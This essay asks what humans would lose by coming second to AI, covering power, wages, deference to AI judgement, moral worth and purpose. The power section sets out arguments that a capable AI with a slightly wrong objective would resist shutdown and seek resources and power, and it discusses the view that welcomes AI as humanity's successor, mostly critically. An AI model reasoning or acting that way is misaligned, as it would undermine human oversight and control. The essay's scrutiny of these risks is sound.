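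### Power and the second species argument

Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. By that definition, gorillas come second to people. They are much stronger than we are, but human decisions determine how much forest they keep. Russell told the NZ Herald that the apes have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". His "gorilla problem" is the question of whether people can avoid the same position alongside much more intelligent machines. Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?* notes that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by chance, whereas people are building AI on purpose.

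The gorilla comparison belongs to a broader "second species" argument. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Humans control what happens to other species mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. If something with better cognitive abilities appears, humans will therefore lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
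3. AI will have better cognitive abilities than humans.

The second premise contains two claims, that people would lose control and that value would be lost. People could lose control to machines that treated them well, so the second claim needs a further reason, such as the machines having aims that conflict with ours.

Noah Smith's comparison of AI to a tiger in the house assumes only that humans lose control of AI. People usually keep pets that are smaller and weaker than they are, Smith writes, so that they can train them and restrain them if necessary. A tiger's owner depends on its good behaviour, even if it never attacks. This helps to explain why, two months before he warned about the tiger, Smith (2025) wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that he was not very afraid of superintelligent AI destroying humanity.

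The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sums up the argument as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans", but considers it far from airtight. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, offers a more careful version with six premises, each about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. This AI will also make plans and understand what it could gain from having power over people.
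2. There will be strong incentives to build it.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways that do great harm, on the order of $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

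Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later. An argument with this many premises can have a low overall probability even if each premise is likely. If each had a 60% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all six being true would be 0.6⁶, or about 5%.

Calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for decades without gaining any power. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, lists this among arguments that "hardly merit refutation", but it is a counterexample to the idea that any superior ability brings power. Other animals provide similar evidence. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, which sometimes kill them. Among animals,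 humans may be the only clear case of intelligence leading to dominance.

Some abilities matter much more for power than others. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, argues that people control the world by coordinating complex societies and using advanced technology, and that AI will eventually be better at tasks of this kind. A calculator is better than people at arithmetic, but it has none of the properties in Carlsmith's first premise, which are advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. AI also wouldn't have to be better at everything, since a machine that miscounted coffee mugs could still be better than people at strategy. Russell notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but this hasn't protected them.

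How much power AI gains will depend partly on its abilities and partly on which jobs people give it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a model can act more directly if it controls tools or infrastructure than if it can only write, though its writing can still have a lot of influence if people act on it. A much less capable system could have serious effects if it ran something critical, such as a power grid.

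**Human power may come from culture.** People had large brains long before they had cities or guns. Carlsmith grants that a single person without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that adaptive intelligence belongs to a "collective brain" of people who learn from one another, rather than to any individual. If so, the first premise of the second species argument is wrong as it stands. A machine cleverer than any one person might still be much less powerful than a civilisation.

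If humans are dominant because they accumulate knowledge, they could still come second to an AI that accumulates it faster. Language models start with much of what people have written, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that millions of copies could exchange information far faster than people can by speaking or writing. Some participants in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion, doubted that this would be enough. They argued that people pass on far more knowledge than chimpanzees, who pass on very little, whereas AI would only do faster what people already do. Another participant replied that someone who was awake for just one day a month would have only 120 days to keep up with ten years of change.

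The culture objection also shows how much AI would need from people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that dealing with the real world takes sensors, robots, scientific instruments and collective human activity, so no independent AI system could do it by computation alone. That makes a sudden takeover by a single program harder to imagine, but it is less reassuring about a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand over more and more work because machines do it better.

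**AI is not one species.** The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology and criticise both utopian and dystopian writers for treating it as "akin to a separate species". Different companies build AI systems for different purposes, and one system might stop another. For example, a bank might use AI to catch a fraudster who also uses AI.

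Gorillas lost their forests to farmers, loggers and miners who had no common plan and often competed with one another. Rivalry between machines would likewise protect people only if some of the machines reliably acted in people's interests.

The less intelligent side can still win some conflicts. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel beats a cleverer opponent, who now has to swerve or crash. People might keep some power over smarter machines in the same way, by making commitments that nobody can argue them out of, such as an automatic rule that cuts off a data centre's electricity.

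**People choose which AI systems to build.** Carlsmith thinks this is the most important difference between people and chimpanzees, which did nothing to steer human evolution. Developers choose an AI system's training, test its behaviour and decide what it can access. They could also hold back its abilities, for example through OpenAI's proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people.

Russell replies that nobody knows how to completely and correctly specify what people want. A machine with a slightly wrong objective would pursue it anyway. Even without fearing death or wanting to dominate anyone, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not achieve the objective once it was off. More generally, money, allies and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a capable planner might seek them whatever its final aim.

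This reasoning has a gap, because something can be useful to a system without the system seeking it. A delivery robot would travel faster if it controlled all the city's traffic lights, but a well-designed robot would deliver its parcels without trying to control them. Russell himself proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to ask before acting and to accept correction. No one knows how well such restraints would work on a system much cleverer than its designers.

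Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would correct its own bad aims. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces this hope to the Kantian tradition, in which greater rationality brings a better understanding of morality and a better ability to act on it. According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, by contrast, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing certain addresses when it becomes a better driver. The example is convincing for cars, but a Kantian could reply that a car doesn't reason about its goals at all. Relying on the Kantian view would still be reckless, because people can understand that something is wrong and do it anyway.

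Humans could therefore come second in ability without coming second in power, but they would have to work to keep their power, which they never had to do with chimpanzees. Some people could also lose power to others. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies, whether or not it escaped human control. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) raises a similar concern about well-behaved systems, which might still change the world in ways that nobody foresaw.

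### What a person's work would be worth

The usual argument that people would still be hired even if a machine did everything better is based on comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage at a job if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, even if others are better at it. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith describes a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because his own time is much more valuable when spent on deals.

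Smith applies this to AI with invented figures. Suppose that a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by acting as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour, and less at anything else. Together they produce $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patients, but less than $1,200 if the AI sees the patients and the human does something else. The human doctor therefore keeps her job, even though the AI would produce five times as much doing it.

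Comparative advantage shows that people could always do something useful, but it doesn't guarantee them a living. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that it says nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gains. Suppose an AI system takes one hour, at a cost of $2, to do a task that takes a person ten hours. Customers can have the finished work for $2, so they won't pay a person more than that for the same result. The most the person can earn is

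$2 / 10 hours = $0.20 an hour.

The economist Pascual Restrepo has a general version of this rule. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and finds that wages approach the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what people do. His slides for *We Wont Be Missed* express the total amount of any kind of work as

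X = L + Q/α.

L is human labour, Q is the computing power used on that work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. An hour of labour can therefore earn no more than α times the price of computing power. In the example above, α is a tenth of an hour of AI time and the price is $2 per hour, so the most a person can earn is $0.20 an hour.

Whether it makes sense to pay a person instead of using AI depends on the price of computing power, which is very high in Smith's example. Replacing the doctor's appointment would take a fifth of the computing power, which could produce $400 of engineering instead, so it makes sense to keep paying her $200. A person who needs ten hours to match one hour of AI time can earn $20 an hour only if that hour of AI time costs at least $200.

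Smith argues that computing power will always have valuable uses, however much of it there is, because a richer society wants more from AI. That is a good reason to expect its price to stay above zero, but not necessarily high. If companies can easily add chips, competition will push the price of AI time down towards the cost of supplying it. Scarcity protects wages only when something holds back supply. The cost of a chip factory, which has tended to double every four years, could do this, and so could a legal limit on data centres. When Smith republished his post in 2026, he said readers could see it as an argument for some limit of that kind.

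Humans could lose out to AI as horses lost out to cars. Horses kept a comparative advantage at pulling things after cars arrived, but the land for their stables and the time people spent looking after them became more valuable for other purposes. People and AI both need energy and land. Steve Newman argues on Second Thoughts that without government intervention, AI could bid up the price of such resources until a person's salary no longer covered food and housing. Smith accepts that this could happen but expects most governments to prevent it.

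Restrepo is more hopeful about wages. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that average wages would be higher in a world with AGI "if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources". He expects much of the computing power to go to work critical for future progress, such as fusion energy or defence against asteroids, which could leave large parts of the labour market unchanged. His condition leaves out land and energy, so it doesn't answer Newman. Even if it held, workers' share of income would fall towards zero. For example, if total income rose from $100 to $12,000 while total wages rose from $60 to $120, workers would earn twice as much, but their share would drop from 60% to 1%.

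A preference for human work would avoid the limit, because a machine could not supply what the customer wanted. *Comparative advantage of humans and AI* suggests that people may want human doctors, teachers, therapists or coaches even if AI is technically better. If an hour with an AI coach costs $2 and a client would pay $40 more for a human, the human can charge up to $42. But the client needs to have the money, and if most other wages had collapsed, the coach would depend on customers who owned land or chips or received government payments.

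### Deferring to a better judge

People often accept someone else's judgement without giving up any power. A patient can take a doctor's word about a scan and still refuse the operation. Ability matters more for authority than for power, since it usually makes sense to believe whoever is more likely to be right.

Suppose a doctor gets 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, an AI system gets 95% right, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 23% of cases, with the AI right in 19% and the doctor right in 4%. If the doctor can't tell which disagreements are which, she should always defer. Her patients then get the right diagnosis 95% of the time, instead of 80% if she always overrules the AI. But if a further test can settle each disagreement, the only remaining errors are the cases where both are wrong, and accuracy rises to

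1 − (0.05 × 0.20) = 99%.

The doctor still improves the result, even though she is a much worse judge than the AI. She would not be obsolete until the AI performed as well alone as with human help.

If nobody can check the answers, patients lose those four percentage points. The doctor also loses her evidence that the AI is right 95% of the time, because that figure has to come from earlier cases in which people found out the truth. The AI might be worse on a new disease or in a different hospital, and no one would notice. If it learned from doctors' records, it might also share their mistakes, so its agreement with doctors would be less reassuring than it looked.

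The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that people may hardly need to defer to an AI when its work can be checked. The proof is far too long for anyone to read, but mathematicians didn't have to trust Claude, because the programs that checked the proof don't depend on how Claude found it. People still have to make sure that the statement the computer checked is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short enough to read. Mathematicians don't yet have a readable explanation of why the hypothesis is true, which they could teach to students or adapt to other problems.

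Many important questions have no such check. If an AI system advised a government to let a bank fail, the consequences might take years to appear, and nobody would see what would have happened otherwise. The government could look at the system's record on other questions, but because AI's abilities are so uneven, success in mathematics is weak evidence of good judgement about banks.

Deferring to AI can also make the people who would check it less capable. Russell told CNN (2023) that people who depended too much on AI might lose "the incentive to learn and to be capable of anything". In the medical example, the AI is right in 83% of disagreements. If the doctor falls out of practice and her accuracy drops to 60%, that share rises to 93%. Her reasons to defer grow stronger as her skills decline, so each step towards dependence can look sensible at the time.

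Some decisions belong to the person they affect, even if an AI system can predict the outcome more accurately. A system might correctly predict that an operation would give a patient two more years of life but leave her in constant pain. It might even predict which choice she would regret. She should probably listen, but she has the right to decide whether the extra years are worth the pain, even if the system can forecast her feelings better than she can.

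### Intelligence and moral worth

A being has moral standing if its interests matter for its own sake. Hardly anyone thinks that a professor's broken leg matters more than a slow learner's, or that a person with a severe intellectual disability has less right than others to be free from pain. Anyone who says that AI would be worth more than people because it is more intelligent has to explain why more intelligent people aren't worth more than others.

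Animals are a harder case, because most people would save a human before a mouse and might give the human's richer mental life as the reason. But a person's plans, friendships and hopes matter here because they give her more to lose, not because they make her better at solving problems. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a superintelligence would deserve priority over us for its intelligence alone. Being better at solving problems and having more to lose may go together in animals but not in machines. A program that proves theorems but experiences nothing and cares about nothing would have no more to lose than a calculator.

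If an AI system had experiences, its claim to moral standing would rest on them. Philosophers disagree about how strong that claim could be. Some think that interests count in proportion to how much a being can gain or lose, so a machine with a vast inner life might have higher moral standing than humans. Others think that every being above a certain threshold counts equally, so humans and such machines would have equal moral standing.

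In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith warns against thinking of AI only as a tool or a competitor, and suggests that some systems may also be "fellow creatures". He worries that people might lose power, without ever agreeing to it, to systems they no longer control, but his argument doesn't assume that humans should always be in charge.

Some writers go further and welcome AI as humanity's successor. Arena's essay *The Silicon Man* starts from Elon Musk's remark that humanity may be a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. The essay imagines aliens arriving in 10,000 years to find only machines, and asks whether human life would have had a meaning. It answers that it could have, because if the universe has a meaning, minds far greater than ours are more likely to find it, so humanity's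 purpose might be to create them. The essay also compares people to immigrants who gave up their old lives for their children, and points out that today's models learn from almost everything people have written, so the machines that succeed us would not be complete strangers.

The successor view has some appeal, since most people don't think the future has to belong to beings exactly like themselves, and a universe full of flourishing minds that grew out of human culture could be wonderful. But its supporters need a separate reason to think the machines' future would be good, because having an important effect is not the same as having a good purpose. The essay itself discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in which people learn that aliens bred them for food. This would explain why humans exist and what they are for, but few people would accept it as the meaning of their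 lives.

One common reply is that nothing has value unless it has value to someone. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, and a discovery is good for those who enjoy or use it. If the machines experienced nothing, they could fill the galaxy with brilliant engineering and none of it would be good for anyone. Some philosophers think that beauty or knowledge has value even if nobody benefits from it, but most of them would still want the future to contain someone who could appreciate it.

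If the machines had good lives, those lives would matter, but they would not cancel the interests of the people already here, most of whom would like to go on living and see their own children grow up. The immigrants in the essay's comparison chose their sacrifice, and their children could flourish without replacing their parents.

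## Does purpose depend on being first?

People could keep their income and their power and still feel that AI had taken something from them. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, describes a dread that has come over him about once a week since ChatGPT appeared. What troubles him most is the thought that machines might do all of people's work well, including philosophy, and leave nobody with anything to discover or anyone to help. His fear suggests an argument:

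1. Much of the purpose in people's lives comes from what they achieve.
2. An achievement gives purpose only if it was needed or outstanding.
3. If machines do everything better than people, nothing people do will be needed or outstanding.
4. So if machines do everything better, people will lose much of the purpose in their lives.

Purpose here means having a worthwhile aim that takes effort to reach. It differs from happiness, since someone on a pleasant drug could be very happy and have no aim.

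The argument also depends on how much machines take over. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and considers it a fairly superficial problem. People could learn to live well through art, sport, nature and conversation, as some leisured groups have done before. "Deep redundancy" would affect leisure too. Someone without a job can still run to get fit or study Spanish to speak it, but in Bostrom's far future, tiny machines could exercise her body while she slept, and brain editing could give her a knowledge of Spanish.

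Such machines may never exist, but more ordinary ones can still make some work redundant. Some philosophers use "superefficiency" to describe machines that do a job much faster and more reliably than people. These machines already exist in many fields, and they can replace a worker whether or not they count as intelligent.

### How much of purpose is achievement

Lederman grew up in a home where scientists were heroes, and came to think that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. Others have emphasised service. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, a factory manager promises that his robots will free everyone from the degradation of labour. His engineer replies that there was "something good in service". The young Karl Marx thought that people fully realised their nature by producing what others needed.

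Lederman suspects that such views owe a lot to how philosophers grow up, because most people's work is much worse than a philosopher's. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, who had left a factory job in Sichuan and cycled to Tibet, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" about doing as he pleased. Many overworked young Chinese people took up the idea. The philosopher John Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) accepts that some people love their jobs, but argues that working conditions are bad and getting worse, because jobs are becoming less secure, employers have too much control, and work takes up more and more of people's time and thoughts.

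But Danaher also questions the hope that automation would simply free people to do what they love. Technology that could end unpleasant work would probably displace people from scientific discovery and the relief of suffering as well. Even if it only assisted them, it might make these pursuits so easy that people could take little credit for the results.

Not everyone wants this kind of purpose. One retired reader of Lederman's essay replied that he had spent four years on films, books and video games without looking for meaning, and was happy. Another reader thought most people could not find meaning without aims beyond games. Both may be right about different people.

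A life may also have meaning without achievement. Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of the subject, holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to be a good person who loves and appreciates the good things around her. Many people spend their last years roughly this way, and few of us would call those years pointless. Still, someone who has spent her life trying to cure a disease might not accept admiring a cure as a substitute for finding one. Achievement therefore gives many people, though not all, much of their purpose.

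### A cot for a grandchild

Suppose a man spends the winter building a cot for his first grandchild. His work might matter because the baby gets a safe place to sleep, because he enjoys the carpentry, because he made the cot himself, or because he made it for her. A shop could sell her parents a better cot, so she would have slept safely without his work. That makes the first reason much weaker but barely affects the others. An achievement can therefore give purpose without being needed or outstanding, so the second premise is false as it stands.

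The philosopher Bernard Suits based his theory of games on the value of the activity itself. In *The Grasshopper*, written in the 1970s, he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer's goal of getting a ball into a hole makes sense outside the game, but the rules forbid the easiest ways of doing it, such as carrying the ball there. The golfer accepts these rules because without them there would be no golf. Suits thought that if machines did all productive work, people would do nothing but play games. Bostrom's "artificial purpose" is much the same idea, with a rule against asking an AI to do the task for you. Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects" because the definition also covers activities such as skiing to the South Pole.

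Danaher recommends a life of games, family and friends. He extends Suits's definition of a game by requiring that it be trivial, meaning that winning serves no higher purpose and the players know this. The skills, friendships and disappointments that come from playing can still be real. He also argues that such a life would suit people who care about craft, because economic pressure now distorts their work. A violin maker who no longer had to sell violins could spend as long on each one as she liked.

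Critics of Danaher reply with a variation on the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a boulder up a hill forever. Suppose the gods had decided that the boulder would roll back a million times and then stay at the top. Sisyphus would have a goal he could reach and an enormous artificial obstacle, but his task would hardly seem meaningful. The example is unfair in one respect, because Suits's players, unlike Sisyphus, volunteer. If he had chosen the hill, enjoyed getting stronger and raced a friend up it, his life would look much better, but his effort still wouldn't help anyone except him and his friend. Games can probably replace the enjoyment, skill and company that people get from achievement, but not its effect on the world.

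A chemist can't sensibly set out to cure a disease that a machine cured last year. Suits himself was uneasy about this, and at the end of *The Grasshopper* he imagines people who decide that a life of games is not worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than the computers' houses and that solved scientific problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the computers.

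Doing something for someone is a more promising source of purpose, because it can create a real need. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom imagines two people, A and B. A wants B's wishes to come true, and B wishes for A to do a particular thing personally. This gives A a purpose that no machine can take over. Bostrom admits this example is a little artificial, but thinks subtler versions are everywhere. A couple who ask a friend to speak at their wedding want the friend's own words. A religious community might feel that its tradition had died if robots performed the rituals.

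Another person's wish for our help can give us purpose only if the wish is sincere. A boy who learned that his grandmother had asked for hand-washed dishes just to keep him busy would probably feel foolish. People might also come to prefer a machine's help. By Lederman's account, Bostrom suggests that loving parents might hand over even child-rearing to a robot that never lost its temper, and that keeping the job for themselves would be selfish. Lederman isn't convinced, because much of caring for someone involves small needs, where the value of helping each other may outweigh doing it a bit worse. A child with a scraped knee usually wants her father rather than the most patient nurse available, though a child who grew up with robots might feel differently.

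### Positional goods and self-esteem

Some achievements do depend on rank. A positional good is something whose value to its holder depends on having more of it than others. In the same interview, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world. One has a 200-metre yacht, the other builds a 210-metre one, and the first adds another 20 metres to his. They can't both be satisfied, however rich the world becomes. Being top of the class and winning an Olympic gold medal are also positional goods.

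Self-esteem may also depend partly on rank. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people judge how well they do something by comparing themselves with others. He imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while everyone else there can sink only one. The man thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a professional star, comes along. Nozick also points out that nobody takes pride in having a thumb or being able to speak, because these are nearly universal. If he is right, making everyone more capable would not make them think better of themselves. His remedy was a society with many different things to be good at and no agreement about which matter most, so that most people could find something they did well.

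If people count machines as rivals, that remedy no longer works, because AI will be better at whatever they take up. If they don't, very little changes. A machine that sank all 150 shots would leave the villager just as far ahead of his neighbours, but so did Jerry West, and West's arrival still hurt. Whether a comparison matters depends on whom people see as being in the same contest. Hardly anyone feels slow because of cars, for example, since people don't see themselves as racing them.

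Nozick's theory is also about self-esteem, which is different from purpose. A nurse may think she is only average at her job and still have no doubt that her patients need her.

### Coming second to people and coming second to machines

Almost everyone is already worse than somebody else at everything they do, so most people have never had a first place to lose. If there were 10,000 activities, each with a single best person, at most 10,000 people, or about one in 800,000, would be the best at anything.

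A person who comes second is still needed if whoever came first cannot do all the work. Suppose a surgeon performs 200 operations a year and 190 of them succeed. The best surgeon in the world would succeed at 198, but she is busy with her own patients. If the ordinary surgeon retired and nobody could replace him, his patients would have no operation at all, so he is still needed. Now suppose that a robot would succeed at 199 and that hospitals can buy as many robots as they like. The surgeon would no longer be needed, and if he insisted on operating, nine more operations would fail each year than if a robot did them.

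Scarcity has protected almost everyone from being displaced by more capable people, because the best people can only be in one place at a time. This is a serious objection to the argument that we have always lived with people who are better than us. If computing power stayed scarce enough, scarcity would continue to protect some people. Otherwise, the third premise is mostly right about whether people would be needed, except where others specifically want a human.

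Lederman also fears that the work of superintelligent machines would be as alien to him as human work is to a cockroach. He describes his own work as belonging to a little backwater of human thought, but he understands enough of what others are doing to feel part of a shared effort to advance knowledge, create art and improve the world. People who will never make a discovery could lose something too, because they would no longer belong to the group that makes discoveries.

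Understanding may matter less to this feeling than he suggests. Few people who were proud of the Moon landings could have explained how to calculate the spacecraft's course. They were proud because humans had done it. Some readers of his essay called AI humanity's offspring, and people might come to take the same pride in what machines do, especially machines that learned from human writing. But that pride may not be enough to give people a purpose, since parents who are proud of a successful child usually still want something to do themselves.

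### "Superhuman" and the list of tasks

The argument for despair depends on seeing a life as a list of tasks, each of which a machine could do better. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects that calling AI "superhuman" already takes this view for granted. In 2023 she asked Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or the ability to reflect on itself could be superhuman just because it solved problems faster. He asked whether she thought her brain was something other than a machine. Vallor was shocked to realise that they disagreed about people rather than about AI.

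Bengio's website defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks". Vallor points out that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for running faster than we do. Rockets can fly and forklifts can lift heavy things, as Superman does, but she argues that he is superhuman because he also loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more so. She especially criticizes OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers only economically valuable work and so leaves out activities such as playing with a child.

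Vallor is right that a machine can't be better at everything, because for some activities it is unclear what "better" would mean. A father doesn't play hide-and-seek better by finishing the game faster. However, researchers can compare people and machines on tasks without believing that people are only the tasks they do, just as a doctor can weigh a patient without thinking that weight is all there is to her. Vallor's point is also of limited comfort to people whose purpose was a task. Someone who became an oncologist to cure cancer may agree that she is much more than her work and still miss being able to help.

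### Copernicus, Darwin and Freud

Some writers see a precedent in the history of science for humans losing first place. Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr summarise Sigmund Freud's claim that humanity had suffered three humiliations. Copernicus showed that the Earth was not the centre of the universe, Darwin that people descended from other animals, and Freud himself that the conscious mind did not fully control a person's thoughts and actions. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, argue that AI is a fourth "decentering", which removes people from the top of the scale of intelligence. They expect it to feel more personal than the others because people use AI every day to write and translate, and intelligence is closely tied to identity and authority. But they think human dignity can survive, since it need not depend on being cleverer than everything else.

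The history is reassuring about losing status. Very few people now feel worse about themselves because the Earth goes round the Sun. Copernicus may not even have demoted anyone, since the centre of the medieval universe, where Dante put Satan, was its lowest point and the furthest from heaven.

The comparison with Copernicus and Darwin fails when it comes to usefulness. They changed what people believed about themselves, but not what people could do or what others needed from them. A village still needed its baker after learning that the Earth moved, but AI could remove that need. Copernicus also corrected a mistaken belief about the Earth's position, whereas AI that surpassed people would change a fact, since humans have been the most capable minds on Earth. The earlier cases are good evidence that people can live without a special place in the universe, but weak evidence that they can live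 without being needed.

### What scientists would have left to do

The scientists Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer are more optimistic. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), they imagine aliens landing on Earth who have already solved every mystery. Scientists would still have plenty to do. They would have to learn to communicate with the visitors, then work through what the visitors knew, which might take generations, and argue about what it meant. Kempes and Krakauer think that anyone who expects AI to put an end to scientists has confused science with its useful products. Usefulness is a good reason to pay for science, but they think its deeper aim is understanding.

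They draw comparisons with sport and craft. A Bugatti Chiron could cover the length of a marathon in about 12 minutes, but nobody watching Sebastian Sawe run the London Marathon in 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds thought less of him for being slower. When quartz watches became far more accurate than mechanical ones in the 1970s, the Swiss watch industry nearly collapsed, then recovered by making ever more ingenious mechanical watches. Some contain a tourbillon, which was invented in 1795 to compensate for the effect of gravity on pocket watches and is now included mainly to show off the watchmaker's skill.

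In a short story published in *Nature* in 2000, Ted Chiang imagined a world where enhanced "metahumans" have taken over research. No one has submitted an original finding to a journal for ordinary humans in 25 years. Some scientists have left the field, while others interpret translations of metahuman papers or reverse-engineer metahuman devices. The narrator insists that this work still adds to human knowledge, and that people might notice uses that metahumans missed because they lack human concerns.

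These are good reasons to think that people could go on understanding things, but discovery is different. Someone can win the London Marathon every year, and a watchmaker can always make another watch, but only one person or machine can be the first to discover something. *A golden age of science is coming* (Noah Smith, 2026) quotes the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange's remark that there is only one system of the world to find. When Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, he found that Roald Amundsen had got there a month earlier, and wrote that he had arrived "without the reward of priority". People still enjoy skiing to the Pole, though they can no longer be the ones to discover it.

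Lederman used to think that the end of human discovery would be an irreparable loss, but he has changed his mind. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still saved an enormous number of people. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, not because it came first.

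The example works because the alien kept the penicillin to itself. If it had delivered a shipload to London in 1900, Fleming's work in 1928 would have saved nobody. An AI that discovers a drug is much more like an alien that delivers it, since the AI's makers would presumably want to sell the drug. Lederman shows that being first has little value on its own, but a scientist would usually lose the chance to help as well if AI found the cure first.

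Scientists might compete instead to be the first human to understand something, as runners compete only with other runners. Being first would be an achievement if the machines' work stayed hard to understand. For example, a mathematician would help her colleagues greatly if she turned a machine's enormous proof into an explanation they could follow. But if an AI could explain any result clearly to anyone who asked, being the first person to understand it would not be much of an achievement.

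Understanding for its own sake would remain. Lederman thinks some truths, such as those about mathematics or the nature of our existence, are good to know no matter who found them. A student who finally sees why Pythagoras's theorem is true loses nothing by seeing it more than two thousand years after others did.

### Grieving for something that had to go

Lederman thinks that a world without needed work could be much better than ours, and that it would still be reasonable to grieve for what it had lost. He compares this to the dying dialects of Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps. The dialects have separate words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried, or seasoned and then boiled, because people there once depended on chestnuts for food. The young no longer speak the dialects, and some buy their chestnuts in shops. Something has been lost, even though the old people don't want to go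 back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

It is hard to say whether the gains would make up for the losses. Hammerton complains that Bostrom suggests pleasure and beauty might compensate for having less meaning without ever explaining how to weigh them against it. Some philosophers doubt that one source of meaning can simply replace another, because people's purposes grow out of their own histories. A chemist who has spent thirty years studying one family of molecules can't exchange that work for gardening, even if gardening is just as worthwhile.

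If purpose depends on being first, the people who would lose it are mainly those who have already built their lives around being needed. Lederman counts himself among them. He writes that he was trained to produce knowledge rather than just acquire it, and he doubts he could adapt, though he expects the next generation to.

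## How people respond when machines do better

Whether people could adapt to machines that do everything better is partly a psychological question. In psychologists' experiments so far, participants have competed with an AI system and lost, used AI to do a task, or only read about AI or learned that it produced something. Only losing to AI resembles coming second, and few studies have tested it. Outside the lab, chess and Go players have lived with better machines for years, and mathematicians are starting to.

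### Losing a puzzle to a machine

*Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI*, by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI advice to businesses, summarises an experiment in which participants played a visual reasoning game against an opponent that the researchers presented as AI. The researchers then told participants they had won or lost, based on invented times, and asked how they felt.

| What participants rated | Average after winning | Average after losing | p-value |
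|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 5.00 | 4.06 | Below 0.001 |
| Confidence at this kind of task | 3.63 | 3.30 | 0.008 |
| Confidence in general | 3.73 | 3.80 | 0.531 |
| Anxiety about AI | 2.34 | 2.40 | 0.706 |

A sense of agency is the feeling of being able to control one's actions and get the result one wants. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if losing had no effect.

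The gap in agency was 0.59 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen loser would feel less in control than a randomly chosen winner about two times in three. OwnYourAI doesn't give the number of participants, but a gap of this size with such a low p-value implies more than 100, assuming two groups of equal size.

Losing made people less confident about the puzzles but no less confident in general. It had no direct effect on their anxiety about AI, although people who felt less capable and less in control tended to be more anxious.

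The experiment compared people who lost to AI with people who beat it, not with people who lost to another person. Losing at anything can make people feel less capable, so the results don't show how much it mattered that the opponent was a machine. The experiment also involved a single game, and presumably no participant's career depended on solving visual puzzles.

Other experiments did compare AI with a human peer. People who saw jokes, stories, poems or pictures became more confident in their own creative abilities if they believed the work came from generative AI rather than another person. They seem to have judged themselves against AI as a low standard. The effect might change as people come to see AI as better than they are.

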